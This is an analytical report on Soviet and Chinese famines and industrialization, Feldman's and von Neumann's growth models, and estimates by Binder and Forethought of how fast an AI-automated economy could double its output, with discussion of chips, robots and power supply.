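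Ukraine had about 1.5 million registered excess deaths, over half of all those registered, but Ukrainian historians and demographers estimate that 3 to 3.5 million people died there. In June 1933 Ukraine's rural death rate was thirteen times the normal level.

Historians disagree about how much of the famine was due to a shortage of grain and how much to the way the state distributed it. Tauger argues in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933* (2001) that small harvests, which he blames chiefly on natural disasters, were the most important cause. Using reports from collective farms, he puts the 1932 harvest at 50 to 55 million tonnes, possibly less. Davies and Wheatcroft object that regions with poor yields sent in more of those reports, and that weighting the regions properly raises the figure. Conquest and many Russian historians believe the 1932 harvest was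 about average.

Allen also blames distribution for the famine. He estimates that the Soviet Union had 2,022 calories per person a day in 1932, almost the same as in 1929, when there was no famine. His 1929 figure is odd, though, because he gives 2,500 for the late 1920s. Calorie estimates also depend on the harvest figure used, and the official figure for 1932 is 10 to 15 million tonnes above Davies and Wheatcroft's range.

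By the table's estimates, the countryside had 37 to 42 million tonnes of grain left after the 1932 collections, compared with 51 to 55 million two years earlier. Seed and fodder had to come out of this. Bad weather caused part of the shortage, but policy had also reduced the harvest. Officials had pushed farms to sow more land without resting the soil, with fewer animals to work it, and peasants whose grain the state had seized had little reason to take care with the next crop.

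Even a poor harvest need not have killed so many people. The 1.6 million tonnes of grain exported in the year from July 1932 would have fed almost 9 million people for a year at 500 grams a day. Tauger points out that exports in the first half of 1933 were only about 220,000 tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the harvest, but at the same ration even that would have fed about 2.5 million people for those six months.

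The government reduced its collection plan several times that winter and collected 5 million tonnes less than first planned. It also sent 330,000 tonnes of food back to the countryside, including about 194,000 to Ukraine. Tsarist officials in 1891 and the Bolsheviks in 1921 had publicized their famines and obtained food from abroad. In 1933 the Soviet press denied there was a famine, and that January the government banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food.

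The Ukrainian parliament declared the famine a genocide in 2006. Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence of a programme to kill Ukrainians and think Stalin neither wanted nor expected a famine, though his policies were "ruthless and brutal" and he was fully informed of its scale. Conquest came to a similar view of how the famine began, but he held that Stalin could have prevented it and instead put "Soviet interest" first. The lack of foreign loans made the choice harder, because the government was exporting grain partly to pay its debts, but it could still have defaulted or asked for food.

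### The Chinese famine

China's government also took more grain as the harvest fell. By official figures, net procurement (state purchases minus grain sold back to villages) rose from about 34 million tonnes in 1957 to about 48 million in 1959. Its share of the harvest rose from 17 to 28 per cent because planners relied on the exaggerated harvest reports of the Great Leap. *The Evolution of Intersectoral Financial Relations between Industry and Agriculture* (2026), a study of the planned economy, calls the 1959 rate abnormal and blames the state for not adjusting its plan in time. Net procurement was 28 million tonnes in 1952 and only 38 million in 1977, when the harvest was much larger.

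Official figures show that China exported about 4.2 million tonnes of grain in 1959, twice as much as in 1957, and 2.7 million in 1960. It needed the earnings to buy Soviet equipment and repay its Soviet debts. At 500 grams per person a day, the 1959 exports would have fed 23 million people for a year. The economists Hiroyuki Kasahara and Bingjing Li suggested in 2020 that the extra exports probably made the famine worse, according to *Gender-Specific Effects of Prenatal Famine Exposure on Educational Attainment* (2026). That study gives a range of 16.5 to 30 million deaths in rural China. The historian Frank Dikötter puts the total at 45 million or more.

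In a 2015 paper, the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that people in regions that produced more food per head were less likely to die in normal years but more likely to die during the famine. They attribute this to the state's procurement system, in which the state planned to take a larger share from places where it expected a larger harvest and could not adjust when the harvest was smaller than expected.

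Suppose planners expect a harvest of 400 kilograms of grain per person in village A and 300 in village B, and want to leave each with 250. They order 150 from A and 50 from B. Then both harvests fall 30 per cent short. A harvests 280 and keeps 130, while B harvests 210 and keeps 160, so the more productive village is left with less food. Meng, Qian and Yared calculate that rural China as a whole still had enough food in 1959 to avoid mass starvation if villages had shared it equally, so they see rigid procurement as an important cause of the deaths. Procurement could have this effect even if nobody wanted to punish the villages, because the quotas were fixed in advance and officials were afraid to report the true harvest.

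China could buy food abroad despite the Western embargo. The Soviet Union had no grain to spare and the United States would not trade, but in May 1961 China agreed to buy 6 million tonnes of grain from Canada over two and a half years for $362 million, according to *The physics of large-scale food crises* (2018). Canada delivered about a million tonnes in 1961. If the government had switched from exporting grain to importing it in 1959, it would have had to give up some machinery imports, but many more people would probably have lived.

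### Did the peasants finance industry?

Both defenders and critics of Stalin have assumed that the grain taken from the peasants paid for the factories. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Evgenii Preobrazhensky proposed a similar plan, in which the state would buy farm goods at low prices, sell manufactured goods at high prices and invest the difference.

In 1969 the Soviet economist A. A. Barsov published archive figures on trade between town and country. Michael Ellman, in a 1975 article, and James Millar used them to argue that farming had not supplied the extra investment of the first five-year plan. Harrison agrees that collectivization did little or nothing to cover the immediate costs of industry. The state had to replace dead horses with tractors, and peasants could sell part of their food on the free market, where prices had soared. In Kiev, rye flour cost sixty times as much in June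 1932 as in 1926–27.

High prices on the free market could outweigh low state prices. In a simple example, farmers before collectivization sell 110 sacks of grain at 1 ruble each and spend the 110 rubles on 110 yards of cloth. Later, the state takes 100 sacks at the same price, and the farmers sell the other 10 on the free market at 20 rubles each, which gives them 300 rubles in total. Even if cloth now costs twice as much, they can buy 150 yards, so farming as a whole has better terms of trade than before. But families that had no grain left to sell, or had to buy flour, gained nothing from the high market price.

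If farming did not provide the extra resources, urban workers must have provided many of them. Ellman stressed that real wages in the cities fell while millions of new workers joined the urban workforce. Allen accepts that farming's terms of trade improved but argues that peasants still paid. The state kept the gap between what it paid for grain and what shoppers paid for bread, mostly through a sales tax called the turnover tax, and used the money for investment. Without the tax, farmers would have received still more. If farm products are valued at shop prices minus processing costs, farming becomes an important source of savings. In Allen's simulations, an investment boom lowers peasant incomes under collectivization but not under the New Economic Policy.

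The two sides partly answer different questions. Barsov, Ellman and Millar compare what farming gave industry before and after 1928, and find no large increase. Allen compares what peasants received with what they would have received under a freer system, and finds a large loss. Both can be right, because much of what the peasants lost never reached industry. For example, cattle numbers fell from about 70 million in 1928 to 38 million in 1933, with no gain to industry.

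Collectivization added little to growth in Allen's simulations, and it lowered consumption per head, which weakens the case that coercion was worth the harm it did. Forced labour doesn't strengthen that case. The number of prisoners in labour camps rose from under 200,000 in 1930 to 1.9 million in 1941, but Harrison finds that political campaigns drove the arrests and that officials found work for the prisoners afterwards. Collectivization did give the government enough control to be sure of feeding the army and the arms factories first if war came, even if the villages went hungry.

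### Weighing the losses against the gains

Cheremukhin and colleagues estimated the net economic effect of Stalin's policies by comparing consumption under Stalin with consumption in a Russia that kept its pre-1913 productivity trends and barriers. In 1928–40 the policies left people as badly off as if they had lost 24 per cent of their consumption every year. After 1941 the policies brought a gain of 16 per cent, because the economy had more capital and more workers outside farming. For someone born in 1928, the net lifetime effect is a loss of 1 per cent.

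The estimate of the later gain is deliberately generous to Stalin, because it assumes that the Second World War never happened and that productivity grew at its pre-1913 rate after 1940. On the other hand, the comparison assumes that the Tsarist trend would have continued through the collapse in wheat prices, which Allen doubts. The same economists found that Russia would have done better under the New Economic Policy.

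A lifetime loss of 1 per cent is too small to tell from zero, and it depends heavily on how much people value consumption now over consumption later. A rough calculation comes close to this result if people value consumption about 4 per cent less for each year they have to wait for it. The thirteen bad years then get about 40 per cent of the weight, and the loss and the gain nearly cancel. At 2 per cent a year, the bad years get less than a quarter of the weight, and the calculation gives a gain of about 7 per cent from Stalin's policies. Someone who values future generations as much as the present one could therefore use the same estimates to defend the investment.

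The estimates leave out the famine and the camps, so no one could use them to defend either. The model follows a single representative consumer, who eats less in 1933 but does not die.

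## How a closed economy can grow by making its own machines

Whether consuming less now is worthwhile depends partly on how quickly new machines can make more machines. Grigory Feldman, a Soviet planner, worked out a formula for that speed in 1928. In 2026 the researcher Damon Binder used a related method to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Both calculations describe an economy with no foreign trade.

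### Feldman's model

Feldman was an electrical engineer who worked at Gosplan from 1923 to 1931. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, a collection of translated Soviet papers, he started from Karl Marx's division of the economy into producers' goods and consumers' goods. In *National Income and Its Growth*, the first part of a 1928 paper, he argued that growth speeds up only if the capital that makes producers' goods increases relative to the capital that makes consumers' goods. Economists mostly forgot the paper after the early 1930s, until *A Soviet model of growth* (Domar 1957) restated it formally.

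In the model, "machines" means all capital goods, including buildings. A machine stays in the sector that first receives it, so planners can choose only where to send new ones. If it takes *v* units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, a machine-making sector with capital *K* produces *M* = *K*/*v* units of machines a year.

Planners send a share *g* of new machines back to the machine-making sector. Its capital therefore grows by *gM* a year, and its output grows by *gM*/*v*. Dividing by *M* gives

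growth rate of machine output = *g*/*v*

The consumer sector receives the other (1 − *g*)*M* machines, so consumption rises by (1 − *g*)*M*/*v* a year. A higher *g* slows consumption growth at first, but later the consumer sector gets a smaller share of many more machines.

Suppose *v* is 3 and the economy starts with machine output of 10 and consumption of 90. If planners send half the new machines to the machine-making sector, its output grows at 0.5/3, or 16.7 per cent a year. If they send a fifth, it grows at 6.7 per cent. These rates compound continuously, as in *The Interdependence of the Rates of Growth*, the second part of Feldman's paper, so 16.7 per cent adds up to about 18 per cent over a full year. Consumption after *t* years is

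90 + 10 × ((1 − *g*)/*g*) × (e^(*gt*/*v*) − 1)

| Year | Machines, *g* = 0.5 | Consumption, *g* = 0.5 | Machines, *g* = 0.2 | Consumption, *g* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 4 | 19.5 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 102.2 |
| 8 | 37.9 | 117.9 | 17.0 | 118.2 |
| 12 | 73.9 | 153.9 | 22.3 | 139.0 |
| 20 | 280 | 360 | 37.9 | 202 |

People on the faster path consume less at first, and the gap is widest in year 5, at a little under 3 per cent. Their consumption overtakes that on the other path just after year 8, and by the middle of year 12 they have made up for everything they went without.

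This sacrifice is far smaller than what Soviet households went through. In the model, consumption grows more slowly for a few years but never falls. The investment rate in the example rises only from 10 per cent to 16 per cent in four years, while the Soviet rate more than doubled in the same time. Damage to farming made the Soviet losses worse.

If planners in the example set *g* at 0.1, both sectors grow at 3.3 per cent a year and stay in the same proportion, because new machines are divided between them in the same ratio as the existing ones. HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, calls this Feldman's second theorem. If planners set *g* at 0.5, machines eventually make up half of all output. They must then either accept a high investment rate more or less permanently to keep growth fast, or lower *g* later and let growth slow.

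### What imported machines add

In Feldman's model of a closed economy, people cannot increase investment just by saving more. If they buy less bread and cloth, the bakeries and mills still cannot make lathes, so some bread and cloth goes unsold. A country that trades can sell the cloth abroad and buy lathes. Without trade, the output of the machine-making sector limits investment, and that sector is usually small in a poor country.

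Suppose the economy with *g* = 0.5 also imports 5 units of machines a year for four years and divides them evenly between the two sectors, as it does its own. Machine output in year 4 is then (10 + 5) × e^(2/3) − 5 = 24.2 instead of 19.5. The closed economy would take another 1.3 years to reach that level. If all the imports went into machine-making, output would reach 29 in year 4, a level the closed economy would reach about 2.4 years later.

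When the imports stop, both economies grow at 16.7 per cent again. Four years of imports give the country a lasting lead in output but do not permanently raise its growth rate.

If the country exports 5 units of consumer goods a year to buy machines, its people consume slightly less in each of the four years than they would without trade. Afterwards they consume more, because the exports stop and the extra capacity remains. If the terms of trade worsened so that the same exports bought only 3.5 units of machines a year, the lead would shrink from 1.3 years to about 0.9.

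The result changes if the country cannot make some machines at all. Suppose a tenth of every new machine must be foreign parts. The economy then needs 1 unit of imports a year to make 10 machines, and nearly 4 units to make the 37.9 machines of year 8. If it can afford only 1 unit, machine output stays at 10 a year whatever *g* is. If it can import nothing, it cannot make any machines until it learns to make the parts.

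The Soviet case fell between these two examples. Soviet factories could make simple lathes, so importing them mainly saved time, but plants that needed the most precise machine tools or the largest turbines could not have opened without imports.

### What else the model leaves out

The formula leaves out labour. *Simple Equations of the Fel’dman Model* (2019), a set of lecture notes, states the assumption that both sectors can get as many workers as they need. By year 12, the economy on the faster path has 2.3 times as much capital as at the start. If each machine needs as many workers as before, the workforce must also grow 2.3-fold. The Soviet Union could do something like this only while it had spare peasants to move into factories.

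Wear also reduces growth. If 2 per cent of all machines wear out each year, machine output on the faster path grows by 14.7 per cent a year instead of 16.7. The two consumption paths still cross just after year 8, because wear reduces both by the same proportion, but consumption at that point is about 101 instead of 118. If 5 per cent wear out each year, the economy at first loses 15 of its 300 units of capital a year and makes only 10, so it shrinks.

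New machines also take time to start working. If each year's machines start producing only the following year, the faster path takes about ten years instead of eight to pull ahead. Real delays were often longer, as at the Stalingrad tractor plant.

In Allen's account, the Soviet capital goods industries received 23 per cent of their own output by the mid-1930s. With *v* = 3, Feldman's formula gives growth of 7.7 per cent a year from that share, but civilian machinery output grew by more than 20 per cent a year between 1928 and 1937. Part of the gap arises because Allen's figure also covers construction, which probably grew more slowly than machinery. The rest probably reflects imported machines, a rapidly growing workforce, and factories that got more output from each ruble of capital than *v* = 3 implies. Because the country was not growing only by making its own machines, we can learn little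 from its growth rate about how fast an economy without imports or new workers could grow.

### How Soviet planners treated the model

Feldman (1929), in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans*, applied his equations to the first five-year plan, which aimed to raise annual growth in national income from 7.5 to about 17 per cent. He estimated that each ruble of capital yielded about 0.45 rubles of output a year, so *v*, the capital needed per ruble of annual output, was about 2.2. With that yield, growth of 17 per cent requires investing about 38 per cent of income (17 divided by 0.45). If each ruble of capital yielded 0.75 rubles a year, about 23 per cent would be enough.

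Feldman calculated from the plan's figures that investment would rise from 24 per cent of consumption in 1928 to 72 per cent at the end of the plan, or from about 19 to 42 per cent of national income. According to *Foundations of Soviet Strategy for Economic Growth*, he wanted planners to make better use of existing capital until the machine-making sector was larger.

Feldman left wages and the size of the workforce out of these calculations. One reason he gave was that the consumption growth he projected "exceeds many times anything that has ever taken place in any country". Real wages instead fell over the next few years.

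Soviet planners did not adopt Feldman's method. *Efficiency and the Rate of Growth*, a chapter on the planning debates of the time, describes the objections to a general plan that the economist N. A. Kovalevskii based on Feldman's equations. Critics objected that he started from values and output-capital ratios instead of physical targets for goods such as steel. One called his coefficient of effectiveness "illegitimate and irrelevant". Soviet industry did give priority to machines, but the leadership did not get its growth targets from Feldman's formula.

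### The von Neumann growth rate

Growth in Feldman's formula reaches its upper limit when planners send every new machine to the machine-making sector. Then *g* is 1 and machine output grows at 1/*v*. With *v* = 3, that is 33 per cent a year, so machine output doubles about every two years while consumption stays at 90. Real economies make many capital goods, and each one requires several others. In the 1930s and 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest steady growth rate for such an economy.

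The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it does not use up, in the best proportions. For example, suppose an economy makes only machines and buildings, and neither wears out. Producing one machine a year requires a stock of one machine and half a building, while producing one building a year requires two machines and one building.

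To make 20 machines and 10 buildings a year, the economy needs 40 machines and 20 buildings. It makes half as many of each in a year as it already has, so it can grow by 50 per cent a year for as long as it keeps two machines for every building. No other ratio would allow faster steady growth.

Now suppose the economy starts out with 50 machines and 25 buildings, and makes 10 machines and 20 buildings a year. The 10 new machines can equip only 5 of the 20 new buildings, so its stock of machines grows by 20 per cent instead of 50. If planners put all the new machines into machine-making, machine output doubles to 20 the next year. In the third year it reaches 40, twice the output of buildings, and from then on the economy can grow by 50 per cent a year. An economy that makes too few machines therefore needs time to reach its fastest growth rate, even if it reinvests everything.

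Economists write the general version as

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *rBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's yearly output. *Ax* is the goods that industries use up in production, such as coal in steelmaking, and *Dx* is the goods that replace worn-out capital. *B* gives the stock of each capital good that each industry needs per unit of yearly output, so *rBx* is the new capital the economy needs to grow at rate *r*. If each industry depends directly or indirectly on all the others, the von Neumann rate is the only *r* for which the equation has a solution with positive output in every industry. With only one good and no inputs used up except through wear, the equation reduces to *r* = 1/*v* minus the rate of wear, which is Feldman's formula with *g* = 1.

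### Binder's estimate for an automated economy

Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculated the von Neumann rate in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables for 2017, which show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and added data on how much capital each industry uses and how fast that capital wears out. He assumed that AI systems and robots can do every job, but that factories otherwise work as they did in 2017.

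With free labour and American plants running their current hours, the rate is 0.61 a year. To include the cost of replacing workers, Binder added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres. He assumed that a robot costs about $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing about four workers, and that a $425,000 server replaces about 130. The rate then falls only to 0.56 a year, because robots and servers cost little compared with the wages they replace. If plants run day and night, as in wartime, with breaks for maintenance, the rate is 0.79.

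At a continuous growth rate of 0.56 per year, output doubles in about 1.2 years, and at 0.79 it doubles in about 0.9 years. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumed, the rates fall to 0.33 and 0.46, and the doubling times rise to 2.1 and 1.5 years.

The next table shows how the rate falls as Binder adds further limits. Each row includes all the limits above it.

| | Current hours | Doubling time | Day and night | Doubling time |
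|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing paid for | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining twice as capital-intensive, to allow for poorer deposits and a costlier power supply | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for structures | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of output | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

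Consumption has the largest effect, but it is also the least certain entry because it depends on what people and governments choose. Long delays have a smaller effect. If structures take two years to come into use and equipment has no delay, the rate with day-and-night running falls from 0.79 to 0.49. Energy matters more than metals. If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much capital, the rate would fall to 0.41, but the same change in copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining would lower it only to 0.77.

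Binder's main assumption, that machines can do all the work, also distinguishes his economy from the Soviet one. Feldman assumed that workers were available, whereas in Binder's economy factories can make the equivalent of workers, so growth does not end when the villages have no more people to spare. The figures depend on this assumption, because an economy with a fixed workforce could not keep using more machines at this rate.

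The estimate is probably too low because it freezes production methods at their 2017 level. When Binder let industries choose older or cheaper methods already in use, his central range rose to between 1 and 2 a year. With free labour, the same calculation gives a rate more than twice as high for the American economy of 1947 as for that of 2017, because industry in 1947 used more workers and less capital for each unit of output. Using more labour and less capital may also help explain fast Soviet growth in the 1930s, when factories hired far more people than they needed.

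### Why the first doubling takes longer

The American economy would need different proportions to grow at its von Neumann rate. Machinery is 1.1 per cent of output today and would have to be 17 per cent. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 per cent to nearly 20, and primary metals from 0.6 per cent to 6.7. Like the economy with too few machines, the United States would first have to use its small machinery industry to build a larger one.

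Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses a simplified model of this transition with 71 industries. The model starts from current output, holds consumption constant and computes the fastest path. Binder tracks the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry uses power and power stations need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each multiple of their current output, assuming new plants start work immediately.

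| | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Machinery and primary metals double within months because they start so small and get most of the new capital. Utilities double slowly because they already hold a large share of the capital stock, and little existing equipment can help expand them. By the third doubling, utilities take 1.5 years to double at current hours and 1.1 years running day and night, close to the von Neumann rate. Average delays of about four to six months would lengthen the 2.4 years to about four.

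These figures come from a model whose planner sees the whole economy and never invests in the wrong industry. The Soviet planners of 1928 also knew they wanted more machinery, but still built furnaces without steel and factories without bearings. Binder's times are therefore best read as the shortest that 2017 production methods allow.

A simpler calculation shows how a new automated sector could grow inside an old economy. Suppose the old economy gives the new sector a share *s* of national output every year, and the new sector reinvests everything at rate *r*. The time until the new sector produces as much as the old economy is

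*t* = ln(1 + *vr*/*s*)/*r*

With *v* = 3, *r* = 0.56 and *s* = 13 per cent, roughly the share of American output that now goes into physical capital, this takes 4.7 years. If the share is 0.1 per cent, it takes 13 years. Making the share 130 times smaller less than triples the time, because the new sector soon makes most of its own machines.

For those first years, the existing economy supplies machines that the new sector cannot yet make, as American and German factories did for the Soviet Union. Even a worldwide AI buildout would therefore have a supplier at the start, but the existing economy could make only a limited number of machines.

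### How Binder treats imports

Binder sets exports to zero, and his equation has no term for imports. The American tables count the goods an industry uses regardless of where they were made, so a dollar of imported bearings counts the same as a dollar of American ones. In effect, the United States in the model builds factories to make everything it now buys abroad, using American methods. This is the right approach for the world as a whole.

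The calculation is a less reliable guide to the United States alone. As with Soviet machine imports, imports with a small dollar value can include goods that a country cannot do without. The most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, for example, come from a single Dutch company, ASML. The world as a whole could keep making them without outside trade, but the United States could not start making them quickly by copying the average American machinery plant. The calculation also values foreign goods at what they cost to import. If those goods were cheap because foreign wages were low, making them in America would take more capital than the dollar figure suggests.

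Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables and assuming free labour. Without Ireland and Britain, whose data he considered unreliable, the rate averages 0.54 and ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The result therefore does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. But the calculation assumes that each country can make everything it uses, although they all trade heavily with one another, so it cannot show whether any of them could manage without trade.

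The transition model, by contrast, holds net exports at their current level, so the United States keeps receiving more goods than it sends abroad. This inflow helps most in the first few years, when the machinery industry is still small. A worldwide buildout would have no net imports, so its first doubling would probably be somewhat slower than the figures in the table, though fixed imports soon become a tiny part of a fast-growing economy.

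### The one-year estimate by Davidson and Hadshar

Davidson and Hadshar had used simpler methods a year before Binder to estimate how fast an automated industry would grow, in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Both of their methods gave an initial doubling time of about one year for robots and other machines.

The first method compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which suggests that capital could reproduce itself in about two years. (The note gives these figures as billions.) Davidson and Hadshar then assume that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive and that the gains from running day and night would outweigh the cost of labour, which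 brings the estimate down to a year or less.

Manufacturing needs about 2.1 units of capital for each unit of annual output, the ratio Feldman calls *v*. If the new factories also make factories, output grows at 48 per cent a year and doubles in 1.4 years, so a doubling time of two years is too slow even before any gain from AI. But manufacturing figures leave out power stations, mines and railways, which have to grow along with the factories and generally need more capital for each unit of output. Binder's tables include these sectors.

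The second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year would do so in about five months. That figure uses the current price of a robot, which includes only a small yearly charge for the factory that made it. If robots doubled every few months, the economy would also have to build new factories every few months. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the designers and managers whose pay is now part of the cost. They give this method less weight than the first.

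The agreement between Binder and Forethought is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Davidson and Hadshar credit the first method to Binder himself and to Constantin Arnscheidt, who worked on the project behind Binder's posts. Davidson and Hadshar also need a large productivity gain from AI management to reach an estimate of one year, while Binder reaches the same figure with the methods of 2017.

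Davidson and Hadshar are also less certain than their headline figure suggests. In their appendix, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is close to Binder's transition times. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But those industries were small parts of the world economy and could buy steel, machine tools and electricity from other industries. An expansion that took up most of the world's industry would have to double its suppliers as well.

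## From these cases to a worldwide AI buildout

Binder and Forethought based their growth estimates on data from present-day factories, not on Soviet or Chinese history. Someone could still use that history to defend their forecasts, with an argument like this:

1. A worldwide AI buildout, large enough to take up most of the world's industrial capacity, would have no outside supplier.
2. The Soviet Union and China industrialized fast with little foreign trade.
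3. Therefore the lack of an outside supplier need not prevent fast growth.

No well-known work makes the full argument from Soviet and Maoist industrialization to a worldwide AI buildout, so the comparisons here are this report's own inferences unless credited to a named author.

### Who would supply the early factories

The world as a whole cannot import anything, but the AI-directed part of it could buy machines from the rest until it was about as large as the existing economy.

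A worldwide AI buildout would have one advantage over Soviet industrialization. The world already makes every kind of machine it uses, because it has no outside supplier, whereas no Soviet factory in 1928 could make the turbines for the Dnieper dam. The buildout would mostly need more of the machines that companies already sell, at least until it needed machines that nobody had invented.

In another respect it would be worse, because the buildout would soon require more than the existing economy could make. When the Soviet Union bought about half of the machinery exported by nine countries in 1932, manufacturers in those countries were short of work and welcomed the orders. Binder expects investors in automated factories to outbid other customers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Companies would then reopen idle plants, and factory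 employment might rise during the boom. An AI company that bought machines with its software income would, like the Soviet grain exporters, get fewer machines for each sale. But its own orders would have raised machine prices, and its new factories would eventually lower them.

The world also cannot borrow from anyone, so every new machine has to come out of current output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder tested how much this matters, again using utilities to measure the economy's size. If people save half of national output and new plants take half a year to come into use, utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. If people save only 30 per cent and plants take a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 per cent does not help, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster.

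Dismantling and reusing existing buildings and equipment would not help much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of them, with far more in homes, shops and offices than a fast-growing economy would need. Binder finds that reusing the surplus would save a few months at most, because people still need most of it and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

Unlike a worldwide buildout, a buildout in a single country would be exposed to an embargo. Binder argues that if one country banned automated industry, the buildout would move to another, because the profits would tempt some government to allow it. But the new host would have to buy its early machines from other countries. The Soviet Union found sellers in the United States even though the American government did not recognize it. China under the embargo had one main supplier, and after 1960 it had almost none. Governments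 that agreed to stop selling machines to the new host could therefore slow its buildout.

### What AI could replace

Soviet and Chinese industrialization is a less impressive example of closed growth once we count the outside resources it used. Soviet industry grew fastest between 1932 and 1937, when it imported little, but it was running foreign machines bought a few years earlier. The Chinese steelworks that adopted new methods in the 1960s relied on earlier Soviet training. Both countries could also bring workers from the villages, and the Soviet Union could order from foreign factories that the Depression had left idle. A worldwide AI buildout would need a substitute for each of these.

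AI could most easily supply the engineering knowledge. Much of the trouble at Stalingrad came from not knowing things an experienced person would have known, such as how to test steel and how to limit scrap in a foundry. Forethought imagines factory workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI systems watch and advise them. It estimates that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for an increase of about tenfold in total.

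The tenfold estimate is probably much too high for existing factories. The best firms are more productive partly because they have newer machines or better products, which advice cannot give to other firms. Extra workers also add little without machines to use. In the only careful measurement among the historical cases, Giorcelli and Li found that Soviet training at Chinese steel plants produced a gain of only 19 per cent after twenty years. AI systems could give more and better advice than a few Soviet specialists with slow translators, but the advice would have to be far better to produce a tenfold gain.

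Forethought also expects AI systems to follow everyone's work on a large project and continually adjust the plan. This would have helped Gosplan, which drew up balances for only a small fraction of its goods. But Soviet managers also hid their capacity and ordered more than they needed, which faster calculation would not have prevented. Companies competing for scarce machines in a buildout would have similar reasons to mislead their suppliers.

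The world is at the technological frontier, so it has no richer economy to copy. This matters less than it seems for Binder's forecast, because his automated economy grows by building more of what it already has. The forecast depends mainly on whether machines can replace workers.

Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job would also be able to control a robot, because remote jobs include spatial reasoning and real-time control. He adds that the hardware is ready. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine can do skilled work with a competent controller. There is much less evidence from AI-controlled robots, which can fold laundry and put together cardboard boxes. Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than desk work, partly because companies have far less data on how people do physical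 work.

Robots also have to come from factories. By Forethought's count, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. In Binder's transition model, with plants running day and night, the number of humanoid robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* compares this with an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand were extremely strong. The model and the estimate agree reasonably well, but both describe what industry could do if it tried very hard.

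If the robots worked, they would avoid one of the worst Soviet problems, the slow training and high turnover of new workers. A peasant who arrived at a tractor plant needed months of practice and often left before learning the job. Once one robot had learned to pour a casting, its owner could copy the software to every other robot of the same type.

A substitute for the idle factories of the Depression would be harder to find. Many ordinary plants work one or two shifts and could run longer, which is why Binder's growth rates rise so much when he assumes plants run day and night. But chip plants already do, and power stations run for much of the week, so two of the industries a buildout would need most have the least slack.

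AI cannot replace ore or fuel, although it might help people use less of them. Binder thinks minerals would not stop the growth, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and even large cost increases would have little effect on the total. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer but would badly damage the climate. An economy that switched to solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

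Output and capital figures for the Soviet oil industry in the 1970s imply that each extra tonne needed roughly seven times as much capital as the average tonne had needed before. Binder's most pessimistic test is similar, with oil and gas taking ten times as much capital. Even then, the output of the economy in his model would double in less than two years. Depletion as bad as the Soviet oil industry's would therefore slow that economy a great deal without stopping it.

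### Chips, chipmaking equipment and power

Specialized equipment is a more immediate problem. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robots mine the materials for chips and build and run the chip factories. The chips make better AI systems possible, and those systems design better robots. The slowest machine in the loop limits the speed of the whole process.

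The slowest is probably ASML's, which prints the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. The company sold between 40 and 55 of these machines a year from 2022 to 2025. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and one German company, Zeiss, makes the mirrors. Sales were flat partly because of how many machines customers wanted, so ASML may have been able to make more. But doubling production quickly would also require doubling the output of Zeiss and many other specialized suppliers.

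The memory shortage that began in 2025 is a small preview of what happens when AI orders outgrow an industry. The main makers of memory chips, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, shifted capacity to the special memory that AI processors need, and the price of ordinary memory rose steeply. They could not increase supply quickly because new memory plants take two or three years to build. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output, and in December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. Soviet planners also cut supplies to consumers first, but they did it by order, whereas AI companies got priority by offering more money.

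Electricity companies had a similar experience with gas turbines. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to raise its output to about 20 gigawatts a year in 2026, so a new customer might wait about four years. Turbine makers had built too much capacity around 2000 and were cautious about doing it again. The wait therefore reflects how many turbines companies expected to sell as much as how fast anyone could build a factory. A government like Stalin's would have ordered the factory built, but might have lacked the steel for it.

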